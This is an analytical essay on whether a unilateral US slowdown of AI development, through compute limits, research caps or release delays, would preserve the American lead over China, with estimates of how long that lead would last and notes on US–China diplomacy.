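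Chinese progress might barely slow in the first few months, because developers there could still copy American models that are already public. Following American work also accounts for only part of China's progress. Chinese developers would continue their own research throughout a halt, and the argument doesn't rule out their overtaking American developers once they caught up.

The design of the limit also matters. The 70% rule would put more capacity on sale to outside customers, some of whom might be distillers. But the AI Futures Project thinks that if companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could have a larger lead when the most dangerous capabilities arrive, because a rival might otherwise steal those capabilities almost at once.

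### Limits on research and delays before release

If the US government restricted compute or the use of AI in research, ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. For example, halving American research compute would remove one doubling of the chip advantage, and with it 3.25 of the 13 months of lead that the advantage provides.

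A stricter rule would shrink the American lead much more. The 70% rule would cut research compute 12-fold, or about 3.6 doublings, which would erase 11.6 months of the 13-month lead even before Chinese developers gained anything by following. This estimate assumes that the two countries now devote similar shares of compute to research and that better methods keep arriving at the same rate. If American companies also found better methods more slowly, the lead could disappear. ChinaTalk's optimism therefore seems reasonable for a moderate limit but not for the strictest ones.

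In the other scenario, companies keep building models at full speed but wait longer to release them, say an extra six months. Chinese developers can then copy only models that are six months older than before. If their progress depends fully on those releases, they fall from 6.5 to 12.5 months behind the best American models, though the gap between publicly available models stays at 6.5 months. If Chinese developers don't slow down at all, the public gap shrinks to about two weeks, but the best models inside American companies remain 6.5 months ahead.

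Delaying a model's release thus preserves the lead by withholding help from followers, but it isn't pacing because the leader doesn't slow down. Companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese competitors.

A government could limit compute and also delay releases, using the lead gained from the delay to offset some of the lead lost to the limit. That would depend on keeping unreleased models safe from theft.

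### How long the lead would last

The table shows roughly how long each limit could last before China caught up. It assumes that the United States leads by six months, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, and that the limit covers every American company from the first day. It also assumes that American progress continues at a constant fraction of its present speed and that China adopts no limit.

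| Limit in the United States | American speed | Lead lasts if China keeps its speed | Lead lasts if China slows too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full halt, or a ceiling already reached | 0% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5% of compute for research, at first | 33% | 9 months | 18 months |
| Fixed cap on training runs | 41% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 75-day wait, each new model speeds up research by 20% | 78% | 27 months | 54 months |
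| Longer delay before release | 100% | No loss | No loss, possibly a gain |

The speeds come from the earlier estimates for each limit. The calculation is

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed).

Under the fixed cap, the lead would last 6 ÷ (1 − 0.41), or about 10 months, if China keeps its speed. The last column assumes that China would need a year to catch up after a full halt, so half its speed comes from its own work and the other half rises and falls with American progress. China would then move at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 70% of its present speed, under the cap, and the lead would last twice as long.

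The times in the table are based on a six-month lead. They would be a third shorter with a four-month lead and a third longer with an eight-month lead. They would be half as long for a government that wanted to keep half its lead in reserve. The share rule could last longer than the time listed in the table, because its effect fades as total compute grows.

A milder limit lasts longer but doesn't produce more total delay. Whichever limit the United States chooses, by the time its lead is gone it will have given up six months of progress if China keeps its speed, or 12 months if China slows too. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks domestic pacing can delay AI by at most a year or so. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, and the delay would reach the lower end of that range only if China also slows down. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day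 waiting period would fit within even a six-month lead.

These figures are also based on steady progress. Chinese developers could catch up much sooner if they began to automate their own research while American companies were under a limit. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. That would require officials to notice in time, and companies would need a while to complete new training runs.

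### The case against slowing alone

The American lead may be smaller than six months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that it has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index suggests China has largely erased the lead, but that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months. If the lead were 2.5 months, a halt would use it up in 2.5 to 5 months.

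Moonshot says its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, but a joint US–UK government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR, an American foreign policy think tank. Late in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the gap could grow to nine months because of the new chip rules and the measures against distillation. The most recent evidence suggests that the American lead is widening, but observers' estimates of it range from two months to two years, which makes it risky to rely on.

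China could also gain ground in chips or methods. Analysts quoted by Lin think Huawei's chips may partly replace the lost American ones by 2027. Memory is a harder problem. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Such progress probably wouldn't decide the outcome of a six-month slowdown, but it could matter a great deal in one lasting several years.

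Cutting off distillation might eventually make China more independent. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has forbidden his AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* relays a Chinese report that he thinks copying Claude can at best keep narrowing the gap and will hardly ever let a company overtake it. If other Chinese companies reach the same conclusion, they may fall further behind at first. But an American slowdown would then slow them less, and the last column of the table would be too optimistic.

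Some American officials reject any slowdown. Trump said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). If that is right, even a small risk of losing the lead could outweigh the safety gained by going slower. This argument is weaker if, as Asia Society contends, no single threshold gives a country a decisive advantage, or if a company that races ahead can't control what it builds.

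Others think the United States should slow down only after extending its lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, she warns, "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulation. She also thinks people worry too much about China's strengths in areas such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks.

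### What an agreement with China would change

If China also slowed down, the American lead would no longer limit how long pacing could last. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could extend pacing by years and potentially decades. An agreement would take longer to set up than a unilateral slowdown, since both governments would have to accept the limits and the auditors. Without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because neither could otherwise be sure how the other was using its chips. The group also thinks China might follow an American example without a treaty, because it too wants AI development to be safe.

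Distrust makes a joint slowdown harder. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, partly to give democracies room to slow down. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article in Russian state media, quotes Chinese commentators who see the same proposals as an attempt to contain China. One of them, the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, predicts that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Controls that allow a longer American slowdown could therefore make a joint one less likely.

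After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", whereas China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

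Neither government announced a limit on training or research. In August, the Institute for Progress had recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Trump's remarks after the summit suggest that this is unlikely for now. He told reporters that a country in the lead doesn't open its technology to its rival, and that he was "not looking to open it up".
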